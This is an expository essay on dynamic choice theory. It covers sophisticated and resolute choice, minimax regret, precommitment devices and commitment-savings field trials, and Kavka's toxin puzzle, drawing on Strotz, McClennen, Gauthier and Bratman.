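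The wise chooser uses backward induction. Rabinowicz (2020) explains in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* that she predicts her later choice by consulting her present preferences on the supposition that she has reached the later node, rather than by asking whether she prefers $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 in general. The supposition can include what she did before, what she might have done and which plan she adopted.

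In the trader's second scheme, she would ask what she would prefer to do after planning to gamble and surviving the draw. If she would prefer to gamble, she predicts that she will refuse the $3,000, so she keeps her $10. If she would still prefer the $3,000, she predicts that she will take it, and she may pay to cancel the offer, as the sophisticated player does. Wise choice therefore protects her from the trader only if planning to gamble leads her to prefer gambling after the draw.

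Rabinowicz gives up two of Hammond's principles. He rejects separability because what someone should choose from the same options can depend on what happened earlier. He also rejects the assumption that the order of decisions makes no difference, since a wise chooser may find that she wouldn't complete the plan with the best prospect. One could instead include the history in the description of her later options and call her sophisticated. Rabinowicz accepts this possibility but thinks it has drawbacks and limits.

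### What the player is trying to achieve

The trader's profits are supposed to show that the player fails by her own standards. Johanna Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks what those standards are. On an instrumental view, rationality means taking good means to one's ends, whatever they are. The player's attitudes to risk might be part of her ends, or they might only guide her pursuit of outcomes such as money.

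Suppose first that her attitudes to risk and regret are part of her ends. If her end at each moment is to have the prospect she then prefers, she should take the $3,000 when she reaches the node. This abandons her earlier plan, but carrying out that plan is no longer one of her ends. If her end is instead to do well by the prospects that were open at the start, as Machina seems to think, she should gamble, and following her preference for the $3,000 would be a mistake. Hammond's argument requires her both to carry out the plan that was best at the start and to choose what she prefers at each node. Thoma argues that these two demands make sense only on different views of her ends. If she has both ends, she must find a compromise between them, but she needn't change her preferences so that they never conflict.

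Treating attitudes to risk as ends also makes it hard to criticize anyone for a sure loss. A person could want certainty so badly that she prefers $5 for certain to a coin toss that pays either $6 or $7. She gets less money whichever way the coin lands, but she gets the certainty she wanted. By the same standard, the player who pays the trader $10 may be getting the kind of prospect she wants.

If only outcomes count, paying the $10 is clearly a failure, because another series of choices would have left her with more money in every case. But this standard also gives her more freedom at the node. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies he gets. He could reasonably keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that wins him 100 or none, since neither choice obviously serves his love of cookies better. The player's desire for money likewise permits her to take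 the $3,000 or to gamble. She can avoid the loss by refusing to pay the trader and then either taking the $3,000 or gambling, even though she would prefer the $3,000 when the time comes. Neither solution requires preferences that satisfy independence.

Teddy Seidenfeld defends the player differently, arguing that she didn't really have the option of keeping her $10 and gambling, because she would have taken the $3,000 at the node. Thoma replies that this option is closed only because the player always follows her current preference between prospects. If outcomes are all that count, nothing requires her to do so.

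Gustafsson rejects this escape because he thinks it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice, provided that the preference already takes account of everything one cares about. Thoma can answer that this view gives the player's preference between prospects an authority of its own, which makes it harder to explain what was wrong with paying for the prospect she preferred. That is a good reply to someone who uses the trader's profits to prove that everyone should satisfy independence. It gives the player less guidance, because at the node she sincerely prefers the $3,000. On Thoma's argument she may gamble, but it is unclear how she will bring herself to do it.

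The argument also fails for the potential addict. The player wants money both before and after the draw, but the addict comes to prefer a different outcome, so stopping the drug goes against what he now wants.

### Regret over options that have gone

Regret can break a plan even if no random draw takes place between planning and acting. The regret of an option in given circumstances is how much less it yields than the best available option would have. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities, so it appeals to people who have no good basis for estimating them.

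Suppose a stallholder must decide what to sell tomorrow and has no idea whether it will rain. The table gives her takings from each kind of stock and the largest regret it could cause.

| Stock | Dry day | Wet day | Largest regret with all three available | Largest regret without umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | $600 | $600 | $600 | $400 |
| Ice cream | $1,000 | $300 | $900 | $300 |
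| Umbrellas | $0 | $1,200 | $1,000 | – |

The umbrella supplier needs an answer tonight, but she can order the food in the morning. Tonight sandwiches are best, because the most she could regret is missing the extra $600 she would have made from umbrellas. She therefore turns down the umbrellas and plans to sell sandwiches. In the morning she can no longer get umbrellas, so she stops comparing her takings with what they would have earned. The most she could now regret is $400 with sandwiches and $300 with ice cream, so she orders ice cream.

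She has learned nothing about the weather, and she never intended to sell umbrellas. Yet if she had ordered the sandwiches the night before, she would pay $40 in the morning to switch to ice cream, which she could have ordered that night at no extra charge. Someone who maximises expected utility can't make this mistake, because the expected utility of each kind of stock depends only on its own takings. The stallholder could keep to her plan by continuing to take the umbrellas into account, much as Machina's player does with the risk she escaped. But she would then violate separability, because she would keep the sandwiches while a neighbour who had never been offered umbrellas would order ice cream.

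*Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) studies how minimax regret affects a search. The searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize or nothing, and pays for each one she opens. Her regret is how much worse she does than someone who knows what every box contains. Auster and Che prove that, however she searches, her regret is greatest in a case where at most one box contains a prize.

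Suppose a prize is worth $10 and each box costs $2 to open. With one box, she risks a regret of $2 if she opens it and $8 if she doesn't. Her best policy is to open it with probability 0.8, which gives an expected regret of $1.60 whether or not it holds the prize. She should start searching with probability 8/11 (about 73%) if there are two boxes, and 67% if there are three. With ten, she shouldn't search at all, because finding a single prize by opening them in random order would cost her $11 on average, more than the prize is worth.

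Extra boxes would never make an expected-utility maximiser less willing to start searching, because she could ignore any she didn't want to open. For the regret-minimiser, they add places where the prize might have been. Auster and Che show that adding boxes makes her less willing to start, provided that the new ones cost at least as much to open as the cheapest existing one. They suggest that this could help explain why shoppers in a field experiment were less likely to buy jam from a display of 24 varieties than from a display of six.

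The searcher's plan can also break once she has begun. With two boxes, the best plan is to open the second whenever the first is empty. But at that point she faces the one-box problem, and if she applies the rule afresh, she will open the second box with a probability of only 0.8. In their main analysis, Auster and Che assume that she can commit to her plan at the start. They find that large numbers of similar boxes still discourage her if she can reconsider along the way, at least when all the boxes cost the same to open.

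### Rules chosen before seeing the data

Statisticians use minimax regret to choose rules for acting on data they haven't yet collected. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that in many realistic cases a researcher may want to abandon such a rule after seeing the data.

For example, a regulator gains 10 by approving a drug that works, loses 10 by approving one that doesn't, and gets 0 by rejecting either. A trial gives the right answer 80% of the time. Before the trial, she minimises her largest expected regret by planning to approve the drug if and only if the trial succeeds. Her expected regret is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 whether or not the drug works.

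Now suppose the trial succeeds. If she applies minimax regret at this point, approving and rejecting could each cause a regret of 10, so she minimises her maximum regret by tossing a coin. She would do the same if the trial had failed, so the result makes no difference to her decision. This happens because she allowed for every initial probability from 0 to 1 that the drug works, and updating all of them on the result still leaves every probability from 0 to 1. If she had started with a single probability and maximised expected utility, she would have had no reason to abandon her rule.

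Lim and Park show how someone might defend the original rule after the trial. Under suitable conditions, a minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for a person with a particular set of initial beliefs. In the example, this person starts with a 50% probability that the drug works. A successful trial raises it to 80%, so approving is still the best choice. But these beliefs are derived from the decision problem, so they would change if the gains and losses changed, and the regulator may never have held them. Lim and Park therefore suggest that she ask whether it is reasonable to act as if she held the updated beliefs. If it isn't, she has no good reason to follow the rule after seeing the data.

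In their own solution, the decision-maker acts like Strotz's sophisticated chooser and picks only among rules that she will still want to follow after seeing the data. She needs some idea of how likely each result is to weigh the results against one another, but she doesn't need initial probabilities for everything that might produce them. For example, a development economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may be unable to assign a probability to every effect it could have, but earlier studies can give her a fair idea of what results to expect.

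## Precommitment: removing or penalising the later option

With foresight, the potential addict abstains and gets 5, because he knows he wouldn't carry out the plan worth 7, which is to try the drug and then stop. He could get 7 by precommitting. Before trying the drug, he would have to make continuing impossible, or at least worse for him than stopping.

### Ropes and forfeits

Strotz distinguishes irrevocable commitments from those that rely on a penalty. He opens his paper with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus (Ulysses) asks to be tied to the mast, an irrevocable commitment. When he hears the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, he will want to go to them but won't be able to. A savings account that stays locked until a chosen date works the same way.

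A penalty leaves the later option open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but spends the money each time she could save it. She might join a scheme that starts paying part of her wages into a fund next month, charges her heavily for withdrawals and requires a month's notice before she can leave. If she hates breaking promises, she could instead promise a friend that she will save, so that she would feel guilty if she spent the money.

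Strotz thought such arrangements were common. He took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He also mentions Christmas clubs, which were savings accounts that had a schedule of deposits, limited withdrawals, and for many years paid no interest. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, call them a puzzle for economists, because in standard theory a consumer can never gain by restricting her own choices, and an ordinary savings account looks better in every respect.

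The man with $84 shows why someone might accept such poor terms. He would like to spend $42, $21 and $21, but he knows that on the second day he will spend $28 and leave only $14 for the third. If a bank held the third day's money for him, he could carry out his first plan. By his first-day utilities, this would be an improvement of ½ ln(1.125), or about 0.059. His best plan for a total of *W* dollars is worth 2 ln *W* plus a constant, so he would give up as much as $2.44 of his $84 to have the bank hold the money, which is about 12% of the amount held.

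Binding oneself isn't always prudent. Strotz counts buying on credit as precommitment, since the buyer gets his pleasure now and ties his later self to the payments. Shefrin and Thaler add that a foreseen change of preference doesn't by itself make it rational to bind oneself. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner has no obvious reason to buy the fish, but a diner who always orders too much when he is hungry has a reason to phone in his order at three, because he thinks his judgement is better then. The values below likewise use the agent's earlier utilities as the standard.

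### Making the commitment hold

The addict has to bind himself before his preference shifts, because after the first dose he will no longer want to. Likewise, Odysseus had to be tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. Committing early suits people with present bias, who readily agree to sacrifices that start next month. But they may put off signing up if it takes effort today.

A penalty also has to exceed the gain from continuing. After trying the drug, the addict gains 2 by continuing. If continuing would make him forfeit more than 2, he stops and loses nothing to the penalty. If he would forfeit only 1, he continues and loses that 1, which is worse than having no penalty.

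Someone must also be willing to enforce the arrangement when the agent asks for release. At the second node the addict would pay up to 2 to get out of it, and the enforcer might accept. Schelling's house buyer faced the same danger, because the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Odysseus guarded against being released early by ordering his crew to tighten the ropes if he begged them to untie him.

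An unforeseen offer can defeat a commitment even if nobody breaks it. Suppose the man with $84 locks away $21 for the third day, and on the second day a lender offers him an interest-free loan of $7 against it. He accepts, spends $28 and has $14 left for the third day, exactly as he would have without the lock. The bank has kept its side of the arrangement, which covered only withdrawals. He could try to rule out loans, sales and anything else that might serve the same purpose, but the more he rules out, the more likely he is to block something he would have been right to do.

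### The price of lost flexibility

A sophisticated chooser in the potential addict's position would pay up to 2, the difference between 7 and 5, for a device that binds him to stop. A naive chooser would pay nothing because he already expects to stop, although he would gain far more from the device, since without it he ends up with 0. So the people who would gain most from commitment may be the least willing to pay for it.

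All this assumes that continuing is certain to be bad. Suppose instead that it has a chance *q* of proving harmless, in which case it is worth 10 by his first utilities. Without a device he always continues once he has tried the drug, so trying it is worth 10*q*, while abstaining is still worth 5. An irrevocable commitment to stop is worth 7 regardless of *q*. The commitment therefore adds 2 when *q* is at most 0.5 and 7 − 10*q* when *q* is higher, which is only 1 at *q* = 0.6. Above *q* = 0.7 the commitment makes him worse off, so he should refuse it.

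This helps explain why people don't precommit more often, which Strotz thought was the real puzzle. He attributed it to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to give something up to keep their options open. The addict in the example knows exactly how weak-willed he will be, yet he may still be right not to precommit.

A less rigid device can preserve some of the lost value. Suppose that by the second node he will know whether continuing is harmless, and that if it is, he will gain much more than 2 by continuing. A penalty just over 2 will then stop him only when continuing is harmful. When it is harmless, he continues, and the penalty leaves him with almost 8. If he can prove that continuing is harmless, he can write an exception into the commitment and keep the full 10. The table gives the value of each arrangement, assuming that the penalty reduces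 his earlier and later utilities by the same amount.

| Arrangement | Value | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 5 or 10*q*, whichever is higher | 5 | 8 |
| Irrevocable commitment to stop | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty just over 2 | just under 7 + *q* | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Commitment with a provable exception | 7 + 3*q* | 8.5 | 9.4 |

The exception works best, but it depends on foreseeing what might happen and on evidence that the addict can't fake. A penalty needs neither. He can take the later option and accept the penalty whenever doing so matters enough to him, although a bad reason might also be strong enough to make him do it.

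### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

So far, a device has been worth having only if it changes what the agent does. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that an agent may also want fewer options because resisting temptation can be unpleasant.

In the model they published in 2001, the agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. Each option *x* has two numbers. The first, *u*(*x*), is its value to her if it is the only thing available, and the second, *v*(*x*), is how strongly it tempts her. A menu *A* is worth

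max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where each maximum is taken over all the options in *A*. She chooses the option with the highest sum of value and temptation. The last term is the temptation of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she chooses it.

Suppose a dieter is choosing a restaurant. Salad has a value of 10 and doesn't tempt her, while cake has a value of 4 and a temptation of 5. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 10 to her. In one that serves both, she compares 10 for the salad with 4 + 5 = 9 for the cake and orders the salad. But resisting the cake reduces the value of her evening to 10 − 5 = 5. She would therefore give up as much as 5 to eat where there is no cake, even though she wouldn't have ordered it.

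If the cake's temptation rises to 7, its total of 11 exceeds the salad's 10, and she gives in. The menu with both is then worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as a menu with only cake. Strotz's model covers this case, and Gul and Pesendorfer show in their later paper how to infer it from her choices between menus. If she prefers the salad menu to the menu with both, and is indifferent between the menu with both and the cake menu, she evidently expects to eat the cake.

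Removing an option that Strotz's sophisticated chooser wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to him. If a person pays to avoid a temptation that she correctly expects to resist, that is evidence against Strotz's model and for Gul and Pesendorfer's, in which resisting temptation lowers utility. If she would have given in, her behaviour fits both models. In Strotz's model, the earlier self binds a later self who wants something else. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that a saver may instead have the same ranking in every period: she most prefers to have her money out of reach, but if she can reach it, she would rather spend it than struggle not to. On this reading, locking the money away serves her later interests too.

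### A government that can't keep its own plan

Precommitment can help even someone who feels no temptation and whose aims never change. The seller of the machine, for instance, loses the sale if the buyer foresees his second demand, so he would gain by binding himself to a price of 10.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argue that governments are often in this position. They assume that everyone agrees on the government's aims, that those aims stay fixed, and that policymakers know when and how strongly their actions will take effect. The best plan still tends to fail, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

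Patents are one of their examples. Suppose a firm can spend 20 on inventing a drug. With a patent, the firm earns 30 and consumers gain 40. Without one, competitors copy the drug, so the firm earns nothing and consumers gain 90. Once the drug exists, a government that cares about the total will want to cancel the patent, since that raises the total from 70 to 90. A firm that expects this won't spend the 20, and nobody gets anything. If the government can bind itself to honour the patent, the firm invents the drug, and the total after subtracting its spending is 70 − 20 = 50.

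Kydland and Prescott's general argument uses two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in response, and *S* the measure of how well society does. People foresee the second policy, so *x*₁ depends on π₂.

1. In the second period, *x*₁ has already happened. The government adjusts π₂ until a further small change would bring no gain, either directly or through *x*₂: ∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) = 0.
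2. When it makes its plan at the start, the government must also count the effect of π₂ on *x*₁. This adds the term (∂*x*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] to the left-hand side.
3. The two conditions agree only if the added term is zero. That happens if the expected policy doesn't affect what people do in the first period, or if the effect makes no difference to *S*.

They apply the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 6%, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government wants to minimise unemployment plus one eighth of the square of inflation. The government then does best to choose 4% inflation, whatever people expect.

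| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps to zero, as people expect | 0% | 0% | 6% | 6 |
| Government surprises people | 0% | 4% | 2% | 4 |
| People foresee the government's choice | 4% | 4% | 6% | 8 |

The government would most like the second row, but people who understand its incentives will come to expect 4% inflation instead of zero, so it gets inflation without any reduction in unemployment. If a rule held inflation to zero, the government would get 6 instead of 8. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker considers the whole future at every step, so the bad result isn't due to myopia. They call the policy that leads to 8 "consistent", since the government chooses it as a sophisticated chooser would.

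The economist Milton Friedman had defended rules because governments don't know enough about when and how strongly their policies take effect. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules would hold even for a government that knew all this. Flexibility still has value, because a rule can specify different actions for different observable conditions, as the addict's exception does, but not a response to a crisis that nobody imagined. The government also has to make the rule hard to repeal, or people will expect it to repeal the rule when the time comes.

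Sometimes it is easier to restrict other people's choices than one's own. In another of their examples, people build houses on a flood plain because they know the government will build dams once the houses are there. The government could vow never to build dams, but it would be under great pressure to break the vow, so it does better to prohibit the houses.

### Commitment accounts in the Philippines

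Three field trials in the Philippines offered people a way to bind themselves. In the earliest, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on an account that clients couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as a normal account, so the lock was the main difference. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. One group could open the account, another received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the third received no further contact.

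Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in the group that heard nothing. The difference was about 80% of their initial savings but was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The average gain over clients who received just the encouraging visit wasn't significant, but clients assigned to the offer were significantly more likely than that group, by 6 percentage points, to raise their savings by at least a fifth.

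Half of the new accounts never received a deposit after the first 100 pesos, so a minority of clients probably produced most of the average gain. Clients who reached their goals seemed content with the lock. The owners of 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date left their money in, as did all six clients who reached their chosen amount.

Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, if they provided documents. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Ashraf and colleagues also noticed that a client saving towards a chosen amount could have borrowed the rest from a friend for five minutes and then withdrawn everything, but they saw no sign that anyone did.

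Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a penalty on smokers. Street marketers offered 781 of them an account at the same bank. Smokers who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test. Only 83 (11%) signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months.

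The main measure was a surprise test six months later, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated people they couldn't test. This is a large improvement, since only about 9% to 15% of the control group passed.

The contract can't account for all of the extra quitting. In the largest of the trial's three waves, about 59 of the 515 smokers offered the account passed the surprise test, if everyone who wasn't tested is counted as still smoking. At the control group's pass rate, about 44 would have passed. Only nine of the 59 had signed up, so even if all nine quit because of the contract, at least six of the 15 extra passes came from people who had turned it down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the account may have made quitting seem more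 attractive or feasible. The difference could also be due to chance, since in this wave it falls just short of statistical significance.

In the third trial, the clients set their own penalty. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people an account with fixed regular instalments. The sample had 913 people, according to a blog post of the same title that John published under an earlier surname, Hofmann. Clients chose a goal, a weekly instalment and the sum they would lose if they fell three or more deposits behind, at which point the bank closed the account. The offer raised average savings at the bank substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

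### Self-knowledge or confusion?

Some evidence suggests that people who sign such contracts know they have a problem with self-control. Before offering the savings account, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. Women who were impatient about money available now but patient about money available in six months were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, although this was significant only at the 10% level. Among men the difference was 5 points and not significant. Giné and colleagues found that 66% of the smokers who signed already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who declined. In spot checks, over 90% of the savings clients could accurately describe the account's main terms, so few can have misunderstood what they were risking.

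But people also lock money away for other reasons. A woman may want to keep it from her husband or relatives, for example, and have no trouble with self-control. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on sewing machines, kitchen appliances and similar goods after receiving the offer. The smoking contract is better evidence that people commit themselves for self-control, because a smoker has little other reason to sign it.

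The failure rates are harder to reconcile with self-knowledge, since 66% of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test. When first approached, 74% of those who signed had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Those who signed may have done so because they were overconfident. A naive chooser who expects to succeed anyway sees no downside to a penalty, so even a wish to please the marketer could make him sign.

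Signing could still have been worthwhile despite the high failure rate. The 66% of signers who failed lost an average of 277 pesos, so the expected loss from signing was about 0.66 × 277 ≈ 183 pesos. If the contract raised a smoker's chance of quitting by ten percentage points, signing was worthwhile for anyone who valued quitting at more than 1,830 pesos, or about $37.

John suggests that her clients may have chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems. When people set their own penalties, partial self-knowledge can be worse than none. Suppose projection bias, with α = 1/9, makes the potential addict underestimate his later craving. By the formula for projection bias, he expects continuing to be better than stopping by 1 at the second node, but it will actually be better by 2. Without a commitment device, he would abstain and get 5. With one, he sets a penalty of 1.5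 for continuing, expects it to make him stop, and tries the drug. He then continues and incurs the penalty, which leaves him with −1.5. A penalty slightly over 2 would have made him stop, giving him 7.

In 2022 the economist Mariana Carrera and her co-authors reported an experiment that tested more directly for confusion. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would cost them money if they went too seldom, and others that would cost them money if they went too often. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people can need protection from exercising both too little and too much, so much of the demand must have had some other cause. Demand also fell when the researchers made members more aware of their own inconsistency. If members had been signing because they understood their weakness, demand should have risen, unless they also realised that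 they would probably break the contract and pay.

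## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan by decision alone

Locked accounts and forfeits cost something even when they work. The man with $84 would pay up to $2.44 to have a bank hold the third day's money. If he could keep to spending $21 on the second day simply because he had planned to, he would carry out the same plan and keep the $2.44.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argues that a rational agent can keep to a plan by decision alone. The agent adopts the plan with the best prospect and follows it in later choices, which means giving up separability.

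### McClennen's argument from success

Hammond took the conflict between independence and the common-ratio preferences as a reason to drop the preferences. McClennen would drop separability instead. As Lotito presents it, McClennen's argument appeals only to how well agents achieve their own objectives.

1. A principle is a requirement of rationality only if violating it makes an agent pursue his objectives less effectively than he could have.
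2. Suppose an agent's later preferences would lead him away from his best plan. If he respects separability, he must abandon the plan halfway, settle for a worse one, or pay for precommitment.
3. If he violates separability, he can carry out the best plan and pay nothing.
4. Violating separability therefore doesn't make him less effective, so separability isn't a requirement of rationality.

The third step assumes that people can choose this way. McClennen partly answers this concern by treating the agent as a series of selves, each with its own preferences. He expects resolute choice to be possible when the earlier and later selves both do better than they would under sophisticated choice.

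*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of a viewer on a coffee break. At the start of the break, she would most like to watch one episode of a television series and then work, and she would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she would most like to watch a second, although she still prefers having watched one to having watched none. Once the break is over, she returns to her original ranking. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would watch the second episode, so she watches none. But she prefers one episode to none at every moment, so she would meet McClennen's condition if she stopped after one.

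The player with common-ratio preferences meets McClennen's condition in some trees but not in others. When the trader charges her $10 to cancel his later offer of $3,000, foresight leads her to pay. If she instead keeps her ticket and refuses the $3,000, she has the same gamble and $10 more, which she prefers both before and after the draw. Without the trader, only her earlier self would gain from her gambling as planned, because after the draw she prefers the $3,000. The condition therefore supports carrying out fewer plans than the rule "adopt the best plan and keep to it" does.

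### Strength of will and a sense of place

McClennen's theory can be read in two ways. Resoluteness may be an inner power to commit, in which case the viewer decides to stop after one episode and has the willpower to do it. Or it may be a sensitivity to her position in the decision tree, in which case she evaluates her options at a node as parts of the whole problem rather than as a fresh choice.

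A power to commit and a sensitivity to one's place in the tree can each help where the other does not. If the player survives the draw without having made a plan, a power to commit is no use to her, because she has committed to nothing. But if she is sensitive to her place in the tree, she can still work out that gambling belonged to the best plan and gamble, as Machina's player does. The self-torturer has no best plan to work out, but with enough strength of will he could pick setting 25 and stop there.

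The readings also face different doubts. Someone who claims an inner power to commit has to explain how it differs from precommitment, while someone who stays sensitive to the whole decision tree has to explain why options that are no longer available should matter to her.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the agent's tastes never change and she learns nothing new, yet she has great difficulty carrying out a plan that would make her rich. A billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will check her intention. She will keep the money whether or not she drinks the toxin.

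Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $5,000.

| At midnight | In the afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Drinks | $995,000 |
| Intends to drink | Leaves the vial | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink | Leaves the vial | $0 |

The middle row looks best, but she can't plan for it. If she plans to leave the vial, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. The best plan she can adopt is therefore to drink. But by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. By backward induction, she predicts that she would leave the vial, so she can't intend to drink it and gets nothing.

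Precommitment would solve her problem. She could sign an agreement to give away everything she owns if she doesn't drink, or hire someone to kill her in that case. Kavka's billionaire forbids such incentives, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act, which rest on reasons for acting. She has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so on his view she can't form the intention just by giving herself a command at midnight. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like regardless of the evidence.

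McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational person who did well to adopt the plan would drink the toxin. Because she knows this at midnight, she can form the intention to drink, and she ends up $995,000 better off than the sophisticated chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but no such agreement about whether to drink the toxin. Some philosophers find drinking it so plainly pointless that they count it against any theory that recommends it.

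### Gauthier's test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) counts an action as rational if it is recommended by the way of deliberating that makes a person's life go best. He rejects the view, which he grants is natural, that someone who wants her life to go well should choose whichever action would now make it go best. As MacIntosh (2022) explains, a life goes better in Gauthier's sense when things are more as the person wants them to be, whether her desires concern her own welfare or something else.

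Gauthier first applied this idea to assurances. When the time comes to keep one, the agent should do so unless keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never given it. In that case, she is free to do whatever she then prefers.

David Hume's example of two farmers illustrates the test. Suppose each farmer gains 10 from help with his harvest and loses 4 by giving it. The first farmer's crop ripens earlier. Once he has received help, he ends up with 10 if he doesn't return it and 6 if he does. His neighbour foresees that he won't return it and refuses to help, so both get 0. If the first farmer follows Gauthier's test, he can sincerely promise to return the help. When his turn comes, he keeps his promise because the 6 he gets by keeping it is more than the 0 he would have got without making it.

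Drinking the toxin passes the same test. By drinking, the agent gets the equivalent of $995,000, whereas she would have had nothing if she had never planned to drink. She could now get $1,000,000 by not drinking, but the test doesn't compare drinking with that outcome.

Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass this test. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 10 while he has the street to himself, and would earn 5 if a rival opened next door. He threatens a price war that would leave him with 2, and the rival opens anyway. If he had never made the threat, the rival would still have opened and he would have 5. A price war would leave him worse off than that, so he shouldn't start one.

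Yet the threat may have been part of the best plan. If it had a 90% chance of keeping the rival away, being ready to carry it out was worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, compared with 5 for making no threat. Someone who adopts the best plan and carries it out whatever happens would start the price war. Gauthier's test depends on how the plan has turned out rather than how promising it was, so it separates the drinker, who already has her million, from the shopkeeper, who would take losses for a benefit he never received.

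If a rival knows that the shopkeeper follows the test, he won't believe the shopkeeper's threat, and the shopkeeper can expect only 5 instead of 9.2. Since Gauthier defends ways of deliberating by their benefits, a critic can ask why he doesn't recommend one that makes threats effective, as his earlier view did.

Parfit (2001) gives an example that makes Gauthier's earlier view hard to accept. One man tries to enslave another by threatening to explode a bomb, and he is disposed to carry out his threats. The second man becomes disposed to ignore threats, because that is the only way he can stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational to refuse because the disposition to ignore threats was a good one to acquire. On his revised view, acting on a disposition is rational if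 the agent has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The second man has little reason to believe this if refusing is about to get him killed.

### Bratman's appeal to regret

Michael Bratman defends a more limited resoluteness. People need plans to coordinate their own actions and to cooperate with others, and he argues that they can't benefit from planning unless they take their plans seriously. He thinks this includes considering how they will see matters when the plan is complete, so other things being equal, they shouldn't depart from a plan if they will regret doing so.

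Under this no-regret condition, the viewer should stop after one episode, because if she watches a second, she will wish by the end of her break that she hadn't. Gauthier's test gives the same result. Without a resolution, she would have foreseen watching the second episode and so watched nothing, and even while tempted she prefers one episode to none.

Gauthier and Bratman disagree about the toxin. If the agent leaves the vial, she won't regret it the next day, because drinking would only have made her ill for a day. If she failed to form the intention at midnight, she may regret missing the money, but drinking in the afternoon wouldn't have brought it back. Bratman's no-regret condition therefore gives her no reason to drink. If she knows this, she can't intend to drink, and she misses the million. Gauthier would count that loss against her way of deliberating, whereas Bratman's condition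 is about how she will later judge what she did.

Bratman doesn't treat regret as decisive, since people sometimes regret what they were right to do. But he thinks nothing makes regret misguided in ordinary cases of temptation, such as spending money one had planned to save for retirement.

### Acting against a present preference

The most direct objection to resolute choice is that the plan has no further effect by the time the agent carries it out. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson raises this objection against a resolute version of the professor with cyclic preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor could plan to refuse all three of the dean's offers and keep her full professorship without paying anything. But at the third offer she prefers the assistant post, so refusing would mean choosing against her present preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

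Gauthier can reply that refusing leaves her better off than if she had never adopted the plan, because without it she would have paid $20 to keep the same professorship. Gustafsson, following Bratman, answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan but isn't a reason to carry it out. At the third offer, she is choosing between the professorship and the assistant post, which she prefers, and no longer between keeping the professorship for nothing and paying for it.

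This describes her options correctly, but it settles the dispute only if each action should be judged by what the agent can still reach, and Gauthier judges ways of deliberating instead. Gustafsson can blame the professor's $20 loss on her circular preferences, but he cannot explain the toxin case that way, because there is nothing wrong with wanting money and disliking illness. Anyone who says a rational person would not drink the toxin must accept that someone with faultless preferences can miss out on a million dollars by being rational.

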